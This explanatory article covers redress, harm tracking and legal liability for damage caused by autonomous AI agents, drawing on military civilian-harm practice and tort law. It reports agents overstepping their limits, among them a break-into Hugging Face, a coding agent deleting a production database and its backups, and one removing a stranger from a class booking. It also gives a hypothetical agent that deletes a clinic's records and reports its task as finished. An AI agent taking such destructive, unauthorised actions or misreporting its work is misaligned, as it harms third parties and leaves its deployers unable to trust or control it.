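# Redress and harm tracking for damage caused by autonomous AI agents

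## What harm tracking and redress are, and why AI agents raise the question

Redress means putting harm right for the person who suffered it, by finding out what happened, admitting it, repairing what can be repaired and paying for the rest. Harm tracking is the continuous recording and analysis of the harm that an organisation's own operations cause. Both ideas owe much of their current form to armed forces, which have spent about two decades working out, often badly, how to count the civilians they hurt and what to offer them. AI agents now raise a similar problem. Companies and private users give work to agents that act on other people's computers, bookings and records, and some of those actions damage people who never agreed to deal with an agent. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

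### Agents and the people around them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds to this definition that an agent plans over several steps with uncertain outcomes, "with little to no human oversight". The lack of oversight matters most for redress. A person can decide whether to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent told to clean up a database does so itself, and the person who gave the instruction may learn of the result no sooner than anyone else.

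The developer is the company that trains the model an agent runs on. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work, so a developer testing its own agent is also its deployer. A third party is anyone harmed by the agent who is not its developer, its deployer or a customer of either. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction between "providers" and "deployers", which *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used to sort 9,001 recorded AI incidents. But the Act does not count a person who uses AI privately as a deployer, which is too narrow for agents because a private user's agent can also harm a third party. Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, reported a minor case from Australia. A user wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking system and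 removed another person to make room.

Real cases tend to involve more parties. In April 2026 a coding agent from the firm Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) relays the PocketOS founder's account that the deletion took about nine seconds and also erased the backups on the same storage volume. The hosting company, Railway, later restored the data from separate disaster backups. Anthropic was the developer and PocketOS the deployer, with Cursor and Railway somewhere in between. The rental firms were PocketOS's customers and could at least complain to it. The third parties were the rental firms' own customers who arrived for their cars and could not be matched with a booking, as TechRound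 reported from the founder's post.

Those who build agents have given little attention to third parties. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), training a model to behave well has so far centred on the company that provides it and the person who uses it, which was a reasonable simplification while the product was a conversation between the model and its user. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, to see what a reader could learn about how the systems work. Records of what an agent had done were clearly visible in 37 documents, and effects on third parties in 30. Only one clearly showed a way for anyone to challenge an action, and it was general work on contestable AI, not an account of a running agent. One person did nearly all the coding of the documents. The counts also describe only what the documents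 show, and companies may have procedures they do not publish, though a complaints procedure is little use to third parties who cannot find it.

### The clinic example

In a hypothetical case, a billing firm uses an agent, built on another company's model, to tidy up a customer's account. The agent's access key gives it more access than anyone at the firm had realised, and the agent deletes the appointment records of a clinic that is not the firm's customer. The clinic spends $40,000 recovering the records and loses $25,000 of income while its diary is empty. Three hundred patients miss appointments, and one of them is treated too late.

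The clinic can document its $65,000 loss with invoices and last year's takings. Most of the patients lost a morning, which is a real loss but hardly worth a claim. The patient whose treatment came late may have lost a great deal, but will struggle to show how much of it the delay caused, because they were already ill. Someone could easily record the whole event as "one database, restored", which would leave out most of this harm. InterAction's *Toward a Shared Understanding of Civilian Harm* describes a similar omission in war, where officials often count only people directly killed or injured by violence and so overlook trauma, displacement and lost livelihoods.

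### From noticing harm to learning from it

Redress begins with detection. The clinic finds out when the receptionist opens an empty diary. The billing firm may never find out, because the agent reported the task as finished. The next step is to record what the agent did, when, with whose permission, and who was affected. Somebody then has to assess the report by deciding whether it is likely to be true, whether this agent was the cause, and how large the loss is. Armed forces call their first such decision a credibility assessment.

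Acknowledgement follows, separately from payment. In *Amends and Reparations for Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, a brief for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, Simmons (2022) treats it as the minimum for any response to civilian harm and notes that a formal apology can matter more to victims than money. For harm caused by an agent, Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected third party may need only the action that involved them, the authority that the agent claimed for it, the name of the responsible organisation and a route to correction. Remedy is the repair of the harm, through restored records, money or perhaps help for the patient. The last step is learning, in which the firm restricts what the access key allows and the developer checks whether its model does the same thing elsewhere.

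Each step usually depends on the ones before it. A clinic that never discovers whose agent was in its system gets no apology or payment, however generous the billing firm's policy is. But the steps can happen in a different order. States sometimes pay before anyone has established whether an attack was lawful, and a clinic with no income this month would presumably prefer partial payment now to full payment after an inquiry.

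Harm tracking connects these steps across many incidents. *"Casualty recording" and "civilian harm tracking"*, by Every Casualty Counts, defines it as an internal process by which an armed actor gathers data on the deaths, injuries and damage its own operations cause. Casualty recording aims for a complete and open record of everyone killed or injured, and civil society groups can do it as well as states. The public incident databases from which Allmendinger and colleagues drew their 9,001 cases are a rough counterpart to casualty recording for AI. Those databases depend on incidents becoming publicly known, while a company's own tracking could also catch the deletion that the clinic blamed on a faulty disk. The practical case for tracking is that it changes behaviour. Article 36's *Casualty Tracking and the Political Declaration on EWIPA* (2022), a paper on explosive weapons in populated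 areas, argues that tracking lets armed forces adjust their tactics and policies as they go.

### Four grounds for paying

The clinic could receive the same $65,000 as amends or as reparation. Amends are acknowledgement, apology, payment or help that the party behind the harm offers without any finding that it broke the law. Lawyers call a payment of this kind ex gratia, meaning that it is made voluntarily and without admitting a duty to pay. Reparation is redress that someone owes because the harm was legally wrongful. Simmons explains that in international law it should, as far as possible, restore the situation that would have existed without the violation.

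Liability is a legal duty to pay that a court can enforce. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, the clinic would have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company must pay even if it took reasonable care. No-fault compensation comes from insurance or a fund, and the clinic would have to prove the harm and its cause but not that anyone did wrong.

### How far the comparison with armed forces goes

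The military record is worth studying because harm in war resembles harm by AI agents in three ways. The first is that the harm is often unintended. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose operators meant no harm. One agent, assigned to retain customers, finds that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and escalates into harassment. Another checks prices so often that it overwhelms someone else's service. Soldiers mostly do not set out to hurt bystanders either, but in war a commander at least chose to strike. With an agent, there may be no person who chose the harmful act, so a redress system that pays only after finding a culprit could miss a lot of harm.

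The people harmed also have no contract, account number or support line, and they may not know whom to ask. Civilians hit by coalition airstrikes have had to work out which country's forces were responsible, and Simmons recommends that they be able to report harm without doing so. The clinic faces a similar problem, since Axios lists a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised the agent and a user as parties among whom responsibility may be divided.

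The party that caused the harm also holds the records. U.S. Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, says that non-public information can contribute to differences between its assessments of civilian harm and those of others. Hugging Face had to ask OpenAI for the full record of what the agents had done (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). Agents add a further complication, which Chocron and colleagues call the observability gap. The victim sees the damage but not the account behind it. The company hosting the model has logs for every account but cannot see what the agent did in the outside world, so it does not know which sessions to look at. Even a developer acting in good faith may be unable to find the harm without the victim's help.

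The differences are serious, and the most serious is probably legal. The law of war permits some civilian harm. The rule of proportionality, as quoted by the Stimson Center, an American research institute, forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage". Harm below that line can be lawful, and amends exist largely to deal with it. Companies have no such permission. The billing firm cannot defend the deletion by pointing to the hours its agent saves, and a critic could fairly say that borrowing amends from the military implicitly gives companies that permission.

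The law on agents is less settled than this suggests. Breaking into a computer system is an offence in the United States. But eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who argues that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, and that the law treats an agent's break-in very differently, "at least for now". Agents may therefore cause some harm that no rule permits but that no one has to pay for. The people harmed would be in a position closer to that of a civilian after a lawful airstrike than the contrast between war and commerce implies.

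States are also hard to sue. Immunity usually keeps a foreign government out of a victim's home courts, and the government's own courts often reject such claims, so a voluntary payment may be the only redress. Companies lack this immunity, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*). This difference helps the clinic less than it seems to. A $65,000 claim against two companies that hold the technical evidence could cost the clinic much of what it wins, and the patients who lost a morning will not sue anybody.

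Finally, lost data can sometimes be restored, but a death cannot be undone. PocketOS got its database back, and money can cover all of the clinic's invoices. Military amends do not usually aim at full compensation. A sum that might be accepted as a gesture of respect after a death would leave most of a $40,000 recovery bill unpaid. The patient who was treated too late is an exception, and shows that damage to data can also harm people.

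So armed forces are a better model for procedure (noticing, counting and admitting harm to strangers) than for how much to pay or whether payment should be optional. No published scheme seems to apply their model to AI agents as a whole, so applying it to the clinic is an extrapolation.

People who want redress for the clinic disagree about where to begin. Supporters of amends want the companies to acknowledge the harm and pay soon, without first settling who was at fault. Supporters of liability want courts to make developers and deployers pay, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to take more care. Supporters of no-fault compensation would pay the clinic from insurance or a common fund as soon as it showed its loss and the cause. Supporters of incident reporting would start with an outside body that is told of the deletion and investigates it, so that the companies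 involved are not the only ones who know what happened.

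## Making amends without admitting fault: the military model

Supporters of amends focus on the victim, whose loss is the same whether or not anybody did wrong. A family that has lost its main earner in an airstrike needs money that month, and Simmons argues that help should therefore come promptly and with few bureaucratic obstacles. An inquiry into fault takes time, and in war it may well find that nobody owes the family anything. The law of war permits civilian harm that is not excessive and excuses reasonable mistakes in identifying targets. Wexler and Robbennolt argue in *Designing Amends for Lawful Civilian Casualties* that where the law authorises such harm, states should have a process that recognises the victims' humanity.

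In January 2015 an American drone strike in Pakistan accidentally killed two Western hostages. President Obama disclosed the strike, apologised, ordered a review and compensated the families. By contrast, relatives of Iraqi and Afghan civilians killed by American forces often received a small payment and an expression of sympathy, but usually no statement that those forces had caused the death. In Yemen and Pakistan, where the United States did not acknowledge its operations, it gave local families no information, apology or money directly, though it may have passed some payments through their governments.

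Money is only part of what victims lack in these cases. Wexler and Robbennolt draw on research about apologies and lawsuits to argue that people also want an explanation, an acceptance of responsibility and some assurance that the harm will not happen again. Many patients who sue over medical treatment do so to find out what happened, and drop the claim once they know. In a study by Lind and colleagues of people who had lost their jobs, 1.8 percent of those who felt they had received a very complete explanation filed a claim, against 19.5 percent of those who said they had received none. (Employers who explain themselves may also treat people better in other ways, so the explanation probably does not account for the whole gap.)

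Another of their arguments is an analogy with a hit-and-run driver. The collision may have been nobody's fault, but driving away is a separate wrong because it treats the injured person as someone others are free to hurt. Similarly, an army that blamelessly harms someone becomes blameworthy if it then ignores them. This is arguably the best argument for amends, and it applies equally to a company because it doesn't depend on war.

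Those who cause harm also have reasons to make amends. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) calls protecting civilians a moral imperative and also "critical to achieving long-term success on the battlefield". Wexler and Robbennolt add that soldiers who kill civilians lawfully can still suffer lasting guilt, and that taking part in amends may help them. They acknowledge that the evidence is limited because much of the research on accepting responsibility concerns negligence. Victims may see a commander who knowingly accepted a risk to civilians as more like someone who chose to hurt them, and an apology may work differently in that case.

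### From cash payments to a written policy

In Iraq and Afghanistan, American forces had two main ways to pay civilians for harm. The Foreign Claims Act covers negligent or wrongful acts outside combat, such as a traffic accident with an army truck. For combat harm, such as an airstrike or a checkpoint shooting, commanders could offer only a condolence payment, which military guidance described as a symbolic gesture and not an admission of fault. Payments that follow a local custom are called solatia. Soldiers sometimes left cards that explained how to claim. A military lawyer then compared the claim with the unit's own report of the incident and decided which kind of payment, if any, was appropriate. Wexler and Robbennolt say the review usually took about a month, but a family first had to travel safely to a base or an assistance centre. The soldiers who handed over the money were trained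 mostly in the paperwork.

A force cannot learn from payments alone how many people it is harming, or why. In 2008 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan set up a civilian casualty tracking cell at its Kabul headquarters to collect reports from its national contingents. General Stanley McChrystal took command the following year and concluded that protecting the population was a paramount objective, according to Garamone's *DOD Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation, Response Instruction*. The central records gave his headquarters some way to check progress towards that objective, although they relied heavily on the troops' own reports. In 2011 the force expanded the cell into a team that also studied how the casualties happened.

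The Kabul cell belonged to a single mission, and American practice elsewhere remained uneven. An executive order of July 2016 made it US policy to acknowledge responsibility for civilian casualties and offer condolences, including ex gratia payments. But six years later, the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2022) described over 20 years of repeated harm "without meaningful accountability, learning, or policy change". By then, deadly strikes in Syria and Afghanistan had drawn national attention, and in January 2022 Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin ordered the action plan.

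The plan appeared that August with eleven objectives. It created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, with an initial core staff of 30, and civilian harm assessment cells in the military's regional and specialist commands. In the plan, the Department of Defense admitted that American forces had assessed harm inconsistently, and it used parts of the military's own accident investigations as the model for a common procedure. The department made that procedure standing policy in December 2023 through Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023). According to *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026), the policy remains in force, although the government has since cut most of the staff who carried it out.

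The plan also changed what the payments were for. Thompson and colleagues write that earlier rules limited condolence payments to "friendly" civilians and justified them as a way of countering terrorism and insurgency. Under the plan, the fundamental purposes are to express condolences and to help with the direct effects of the harm. The purpose affects who gets paid, because an army that pays to win local support has little reason to pay where it has no troops on the ground. Simmons warns that victims of remote airstrikes often have no access to amends in practice. The older purpose would also be a poor guide in a large conventional war. At the Pentagon's request, Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024) studied the new policy for such wars in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*.

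But the change was incomplete. According to the plan, condolence payments had served to express sympathy, not to provide assistance or compensation, so more substantial help might need new legal authority. Under the Instruction, responses still depend partly on "strategic objectives". The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* web page lists an interim regulation on payments whose title still refers to "Friendly Civilians".

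### The procedure in the Instruction

Anyone can report harm. Under the Instruction, units that find signs of civilian casualties must tell their command's assessment cell. The cell must also consider reports from allies, aid organisations, journalists, social media and the public, and the Department must keep an online channel open for them. A report needs a date, a time and a specific location, and some indication that people or property were harmed and that American operations may have been the cause. If any of this is missing, the cell should ask the source for it where practicable.

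The first step is an initial review, in which reviewers compare the report with other reports, to find duplicates, and with records of military operations. They must search a wide enough area and period to find every operation that might have been responsible. A report can easily fail at this step, because reviewers who find no matching operation may recommend going no further. The reviewers cannot have been directly involved in the event, but they can come from the same command, and its commander or a delegate approves the result.

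If the case continues, the cell or another unit assesses whether civilian harm "more likely than not" resulted from American operations. The Instruction's definition of this standard slightly favours the victim. A report meets it if there is reason to believe that an operation harmed civilians and the other information gives no greater reason to believe that it did not. Read literally, the definition counts evenly balanced information as harm, whereas a civil court applying a test with the same name would usually reject the claim. Assessors do not need imagery of the site, and they can give a range if they cannot settle on a number of casualties. They must reopen the case if new information could change the result.

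Commands must assess reports of death and injury, but they assess property damage only under criteria that each commander sets.

Commands used to assess reports as credible or non-credible. The Instruction tells them to avoid those words in public, along with "substantiated" and "unsubstantiated", and to say "information" or "reports" where they used to say "allegations". The wording matters because a command may fail to match a report with an operation when its own records are poor, and calling the report non-credible then puts the blame on the family.

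An investigation is a more extensive inquiry than an assessment. A commander can order one when an assessment leaves questions open, when someone may have committed misconduct, or when the case is complex or serious enough. If credible information indicates a violation of the law of war, the cell must pass the case up for separate reporting. If it indicates that a crime caused the harm, the assessment stops so that criminal investigators can take over. Otherwise, a conclusion that American forces caused harm does not imply wrongdoing. This separation is central to the model because it lets a command acknowledge that it caused harm long before anyone has decided whether its actions were lawful.

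Each command must publish a report at least every quarter. It lists new incidents with tracking numbers, the status of open cases and the results of closed ones, with a brief explanation where the command decided that its forces were not responsible. Commanders may withhold material to protect secrets, privacy or continuing investigations, or to avoid spreading disinformation. These exceptions are reasonable but broad, and commanders apply them to their own operations.

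The possible responses include:

- written or spoken acknowledgement and condolences
- condolence payments
- medical care
- repairs to damaged buildings and infrastructure
- removal of unexploded ordnance
- local commemorative events or memorials

Most of these depend on separate legal authority, and the Department expects that authority to be scarce for repairs in particular. Commanders should consult the people affected where they can, and may respond to a whole community when individual responses are not feasible. They can respond before an assessment is finished. But they also decide whether to respond at all, and the Instruction expressly creates no right enforceable against the United States. A command could therefore follow the whole procedure, publish its conclusion that it killed a civilian, and offer the family nothing.

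### A fuller form of amends

Wexler and Robbennolt published their design in 2017, before the plan existed, and in some respects it would require more. Their table of responses lists amends as required whenever American forces lawfully kill a civilian in armed conflict, whether the commander foresaw the death or a soldier mistook the person for a fighter. A civilian who sympathised with the enemy would still qualify, but one who had acted as a lookout for an armed group would not.

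The payment would become part of an exchange between the people harmed and those who harmed them. The state would acknowledge that its forces caused the death, explain how it happened and take steps to make it less likely to happen again. Soldiers who suffer, or are at risk of suffering, because of what they did could take part.

How the state makes amends matters a good deal. Belgian families who received symbolic payments after a relative's death or severe injury welcomed the money but disliked the letters they were sent, one of which referred to a daughter's murder by file number. After an American submarine sank the Japanese fishing boat *Ehime Maru*, a presidential letter and official visits did not move the bereaved families. The submarine commander's apologies began to mean something to them only once he observed the appropriate rituals.

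Soldiers may hold back from using force if they know that amends will follow. Wexler and Robbennolt accept that this could happen but think such restraint would be appropriate, since the programme would not change the right to self-defence or commanders' lawful options. They consider it premature to argue for an international duty to pay for lawful harm, because states already resist paying for unlawful harm. They hope that voluntary national programmes will eventually create a norm.

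### Whether amends replace reparation

Paying without admitting fault can also help a state avoid admitting real wrongdoing. Simmons reports the criticism that amends can act as "blood money" that keeps allegations from reaching a court or another serious forum. The killings at Haditha in Iraq show how this might happen. The American military offered $2,500 for each family member killed, the kind of payment a family might have received after a lawful strike. Wexler and Robbennolt note that it made no apology and no further offer, even after a guilty plea in the criminal case.

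Simmons replies that amends and reparation are compatible as long as states keep them apart. Often nobody knows at first whether an attack was lawful, so a state may reasonably make amends early. But the payment should not count as reparation, and it should not end or prevent an investigation. The state also has to investigate possible violations on its own initiative, because victims will often not know whether what happened to them was lawful. The Instruction is broadly consistent with this, since the duty to report a possible violation remains after a commander pays.

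The strength of this reply depends on whether reparation is available. Thompson and colleagues point out that amends are in theory an additional layer of protection but in practice often the only one, because armed forces rarely admit wrongdoing and reparation is "rare to nonexistent". If reparation hardly ever comes, amends seldom take away anything victims would otherwise have received, and withholding them on principle would leave most families with nothing. But amends may also be one reason reparation stays rare, because they give armed forces a cheap alternative.

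In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without formally admitting liability. The case suggests that legal pressure can lead to payment without an admission of fault. Not having to admit liability presumably made it easier to settle, but few civilians have a state that will litigate for them for years.

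The objection is probably stronger for companies than for armed forces. The clinic can in principle go to court, so an early payment from the billing firm could displace a real claim.

### The same procedure for the clinic

What follows is an extrapolation from the military text, and parts of it fit badly.

The billing firm would keep a reporting form open to everyone, including non-customers, and would require its staff to report any sign that an agent had harmed an outsider. The clinic's first report could contain as little as the hour the diary emptied, the name of the booking system and a suspicion that some automated tool was responsible. But the clinic may not know that the billing firm exists, so either the company hosting the records would have to forward the report or several deployers would have to share one form.

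Staff who had not set up the agent would then search its action logs, including sessions that ended normally, because this agent reported its task as finished. If the receptionist found the empty diary on Monday morning, the staff would search the logs for the whole weekend. For harm that involves several commands, the Instruction has the supported command lead the assessment and the supporting commands assist. By analogy, the billing firm would lead because it chose the task and granted the access, and the developer would help with whatever records it holds.

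If the logs show a deletion just before the diary emptied, the assessment is easy. If the firm has already erased its logs, the military standard would still favour the clinic as long as other evidence pointed to the agent, such as the firm's access key in the hosting company's records. The firm could then reject the report only if it had more reason to blame something else, such as a faulty disk, than to blame the agent. This standard gives deployers an incentive to keep records. It also makes false claims easier, so the firm would have to check the reliability of reports at each stage, as the military cells do. The patient who was treated too late needs a separate assessment, probably with a doctor's opinion on how much of the harm the delay caused.

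The military comparison is weakest on acknowledgement. Within a few days, the firm would write to the clinic that its agent had deleted the records, that it was sorry, and that a named person would answer questions. An army can send such a letter at little legal risk because the family can rarely sue. The clinic can sue, and the letter would give it proof of causation that it might otherwise spend months trying to establish. Under strict liability, the clinic would have little else to prove. Even if the letter said that the firm was not admitting fault, a court could still treat it as evidence of what the agent did. The firm's lawyers will probably advise it to say nothing. Companies may therefore need some legal protection for early acknowledgement, which armed forces have never had to ask for.

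The list of responses carries over more easily. Repair would mean restoring the appointment records or lending the clinic engineers to do it. The firm could pay the $40,000 recovery bill as soon as it saw the invoices, and the $25,000 of lost income once the clinic had produced last year's figures. It could also pay for specialist treatment for the patient harmed by the delay. Most of the 300 patients lost only a morning, and the military definition of harm excludes "mere inconveniences", so they might get nothing if the firm followed the Instruction strictly. A community response would suit them better, such as an extra Saturday session at the clinic at the firm's expense, with a notice explaining what had happened.

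In its next quarterly report, the firm would list the incident under a separate number, state that it affected one clinic and about 300 patients, and note that the late patient's case was still open. The firm would also report that it had reduced the access key's permissions. It would leave out the patients' names and any unrepaired security weakness.

AI firms would also be tempted to make payments for the older military purpose. A firm that pays to protect its reputation will help a well-known victim such as Hugging Face before a small clinic. It would have no such reason to favor one over the other if it paid because of the harm.

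Companies that settle a dispute usually ask the other side to give up any further claim. Simmons's separation of amends from reparation would rule out such a waiver. The clinic would take the $40,000 and keep its right to sue, and a court would deduct that sum from any later award. This makes amends less attractive to the billing firm, which could still be sued after paying. But if the clinic had to give up its claim to get its invoices paid, the payment would be an ordinary settlement, offered when the clinic most needed cash and knew least about what the agent had done.

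## Making companies legally liable for what their agents do

The billing firm in the clinic example could adopt a generous policy on amends and drop it after a bad year. The clinic would have no grounds to object, because past voluntary payments do not oblige the firm to make more. Liability would give the clinic a right to compensation. A court can order the firm to hand over documents, can decide who caused the loss, and can enforce payment if the firm refuses.

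The prospect of paying damages should also make companies more careful before anyone is hurt. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, make this case for American tort law, which lets people sue over injuries even if they have no contract with whoever caused them. Regulators may fall behind a fast-moving technology, whereas courts can judge each company's precautions on the facts of the case. Companies may also find it harder to influence courts across many states than a single agency. Senator Dick Durbin, quoted by the Office of Senator Josh Hawley in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, expects that allowing victims to sue "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". Van der Merwe and colleagues are more cautious and would probably choose regulation over lawsuits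 if they could have only one. They see lawsuits as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement afterwards.

### What a victim has to prove

Negligence law protects anyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk, including strangers such as the clinic, but the clinic must prove that a company's carelessness caused its loss. Even if no human chose the harmful act, a court can examine earlier human choices, such as how much access the agent had, how the developer tested it and whether anyone monitored it. Two years before the Hugging Face break-in, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a model that, during testing, writes a computer worm that escapes and damages machines worldwide. They also imagined an agent that hacks bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law in both cases.

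Courts usually refuse compensation for injuries that the defendant could not have foreseen, and an agent may do something that surprises even its developer. Many victims will lose if courts require the particular act to have been foreseeable. A court might instead require only that the developer could have foreseen the agent exceeding its instructions and damaging somebody's system. Most developers would struggle to deny that they could have foreseen this, since they publish warnings about it.

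An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. This rule does not cover AI agents, because an agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong that its company would have to pay for. The main American hacking law does not fill this gap, because it requires proof of intent, which *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as hard to establish when an agent acts alone.

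Under strict liability, a company is liable for the damage its agent does, however careful the company was. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a populated area, though van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are hesitant to extend the list. Strict liability also affects how much of an activity a company undertakes. In an invented example, the billing firm runs 10,000 clean-up jobs a year, and one in 1,000 does $65,000 of damage to an outsider, so the expected damage is $65 a job. Narrower access keys would cost $20 a job and reduce the risk to one in 10,000, or $6.50 a job. Under negligence, the firm has good reason to buy the narrower keys, but outsiders can still be left with the remaining $65,000 a year in expected damage. Under strict liability, the firm pays for that damage too, so it has a reason to stop using the agent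 for jobs where it saves less than the full cost, including damage to outsiders.

Product liability concerns both the condition of the product and the conduct of the company, under a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules that varies between American states. The first difficulty is whether an agent is a product. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, software in 2024 was most often not considered a product unless it was part of a physical object. That may be changing. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product claim against a chatbot developer to proceed. That ruling did not find the developer liable, and Bexis (2025), on a blog about drug and device law, noted that no court had yet decided liability in the chatbot cases.

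Defects in an agent are also hard to define. An agent that deletes the wrong records once in 10,000 jobs may have no faulty line of code. A claimant can often argue instead that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. For the clinic, the obvious alternative is an agent that asks a person to confirm before it deletes records in bulk. The UIC Law Library adds that some systems keep changing after release, which makes it harder to identify the design a court should judge.

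All of these rules require proof of causation. The clinic has to link its empty diary to a particular agent, and then to something a particular company is responsible for. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some victims may never learn that AI was involved. If nobody can identify an agent's owner, strict liability helps the clinic no more than negligence does.

### Crootof's argument for war torts

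Legal scholars debating autonomous weapons have already considered harm without a culprit. These weapons select and attack targets without human direction, and their behavior may be too complex for anyone to predict. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagines a naval weapon that patrols a set area, attacks anything it identifies as an enemy warship, and ends up sinking a cruise ship. She argues that an autonomous weapon will eventually kill many people even though nobody intended it or acted recklessly.

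Nobody can then be convicted of a war crime, because that requires a person who acted wilfully, usually meaning intentionally or recklessly, and in this case neither the commander nor the programmer did. States could extend war crimes to negligence, but Crootof objects that punishing people for a weapon's independent and unpredictable actions would be unjust. The change could also weaken an international criminal regime that took nearly seventy years to build. She thinks a ban on the weapons is unlikely and possibly harmful, since they might prove more humane than soldiers.

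Crootof proposes holding states liable for "war torts", which are serious violations of the law of war, whether or not any individual is guilty. Modern tort law developed during the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured strangers without anyone meaning to hurt them, and it can regulate a useful but dangerous activity without treating everyone involved as a criminal. States are suitable defendants because they buy the weapons, decide how to use them and can afford to pay. The law already requires states to make full reparation for violations attributable to them, so Crootof thinks that holding them responsible would mostly require clarifying the rules.

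For autonomous weapons, the state would be strictly liable. If liability required carelessness, victims would have to find it somewhere in the design, manufacture or use of the weapon, which she considers nearly impossible. A state that paid only for carelessness would also have little reason to field fewer weapons. Under strict liability, the state could still defend itself by proving that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

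Crootof suggests that states might accept such a scheme because they resist blame more than payment. In the *Vincennes* case, the ship's Aegis combat system mislabelled the Iranian airliner as a fighter jet before the crew authorised it to fire. The United States offered compensation shortly afterwards, but would not accept fault while others were calling the shooting a massacre. The case is decent evidence that the word "crime" makes settlement harder, but weaker evidence that a powerful state would bind itself to pay every future claim. Crootof also notes that China, France, Russia and the United States all reject the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

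In a second article also titled *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) extended the proposal to lawful acts that harm civilians. In April 2026, Hathaway and Squires (2026) wrote in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that states still owe nothing for lawful harm and often fail to pay for unlawful harm. The extension is contentious. In *Avoid or compensate?*, Ronen expects that a rule close to strict liability would disrupt the existing balance of powers and interests in the laws of armed conflict.

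### How much of this applies to companies

Crootof's point about proof applies almost unchanged to companies. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the choices about design, training and safety are "locked inside" a few developers. A clinic whose diary an agent has broken is not much better placed to examine the model's training than a villager is to examine a weapon's software.

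Her point about danger applies only to some agents. Autonomous weapons are designed to kill, and they remain seriously risky however carefully a state uses them. An agent that tidies billing accounts is not dangerous in that way, and a narrower access key would have prevented the deletion, so negligence suits the clinic's case fairly well. A powerful model that a developer tests with its safeguards removed is more like an autonomous weapon. The Future of Life Institute would reserve strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, which would exclude a $65,000 loss.

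The largest difference is the number of defendants. Crootof treats the state as a stand-in for everyone who designed, built and deployed the weapon. The clinic faces at least two companies, and each can blame the other. If only the developer is liable, the billing firm has little reason to narrow its access key, and if only the billing firm is liable, the developer has less reason to build in a confirmation step. Joint liability would let the clinic collect the full sum from either company and leave the two to divide it afterwards. Of these options, joint liability is closest to Crootof's single defendant, although it may be hard on a developer whose model only did what a careless customer allowed.

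Some companies also cannot pay the damages they owe. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that liability gives a firm no further incentive to avoid harm once the damages would exceed everything it has. This applies both to a catastrophe caused by a large developer and to a much smaller loss caused by a firm with three employees.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to avoid this liability to an injured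 person.

The directive is much narrower on who may claim and for what. Only natural persons, not companies, can claim compensation. They can claim for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A family might therefore have a claim if an agent wiped its photographs, but the clinic could not claim for its appointment records and would have to rely on national rules about fault.

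The United States has no equivalent federal law, though it has several proposals. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in 2025. The bill would let claimants sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for such defects, even to people they had no contract with. The bill also counts financial injury as harm and would let courts infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause.

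Third parties would face two problems with the bill's text. The section on who can sue names attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies. Yet the bill elsewhere defines a claimant to include corporations, and its stated purpose covers harm to businesses. The strict liability rule also depends on the state of the product "at the time of sale or distribution". OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face, so the rule might not cover that attack, which has done more than any other incident to raise legal questions about agents.

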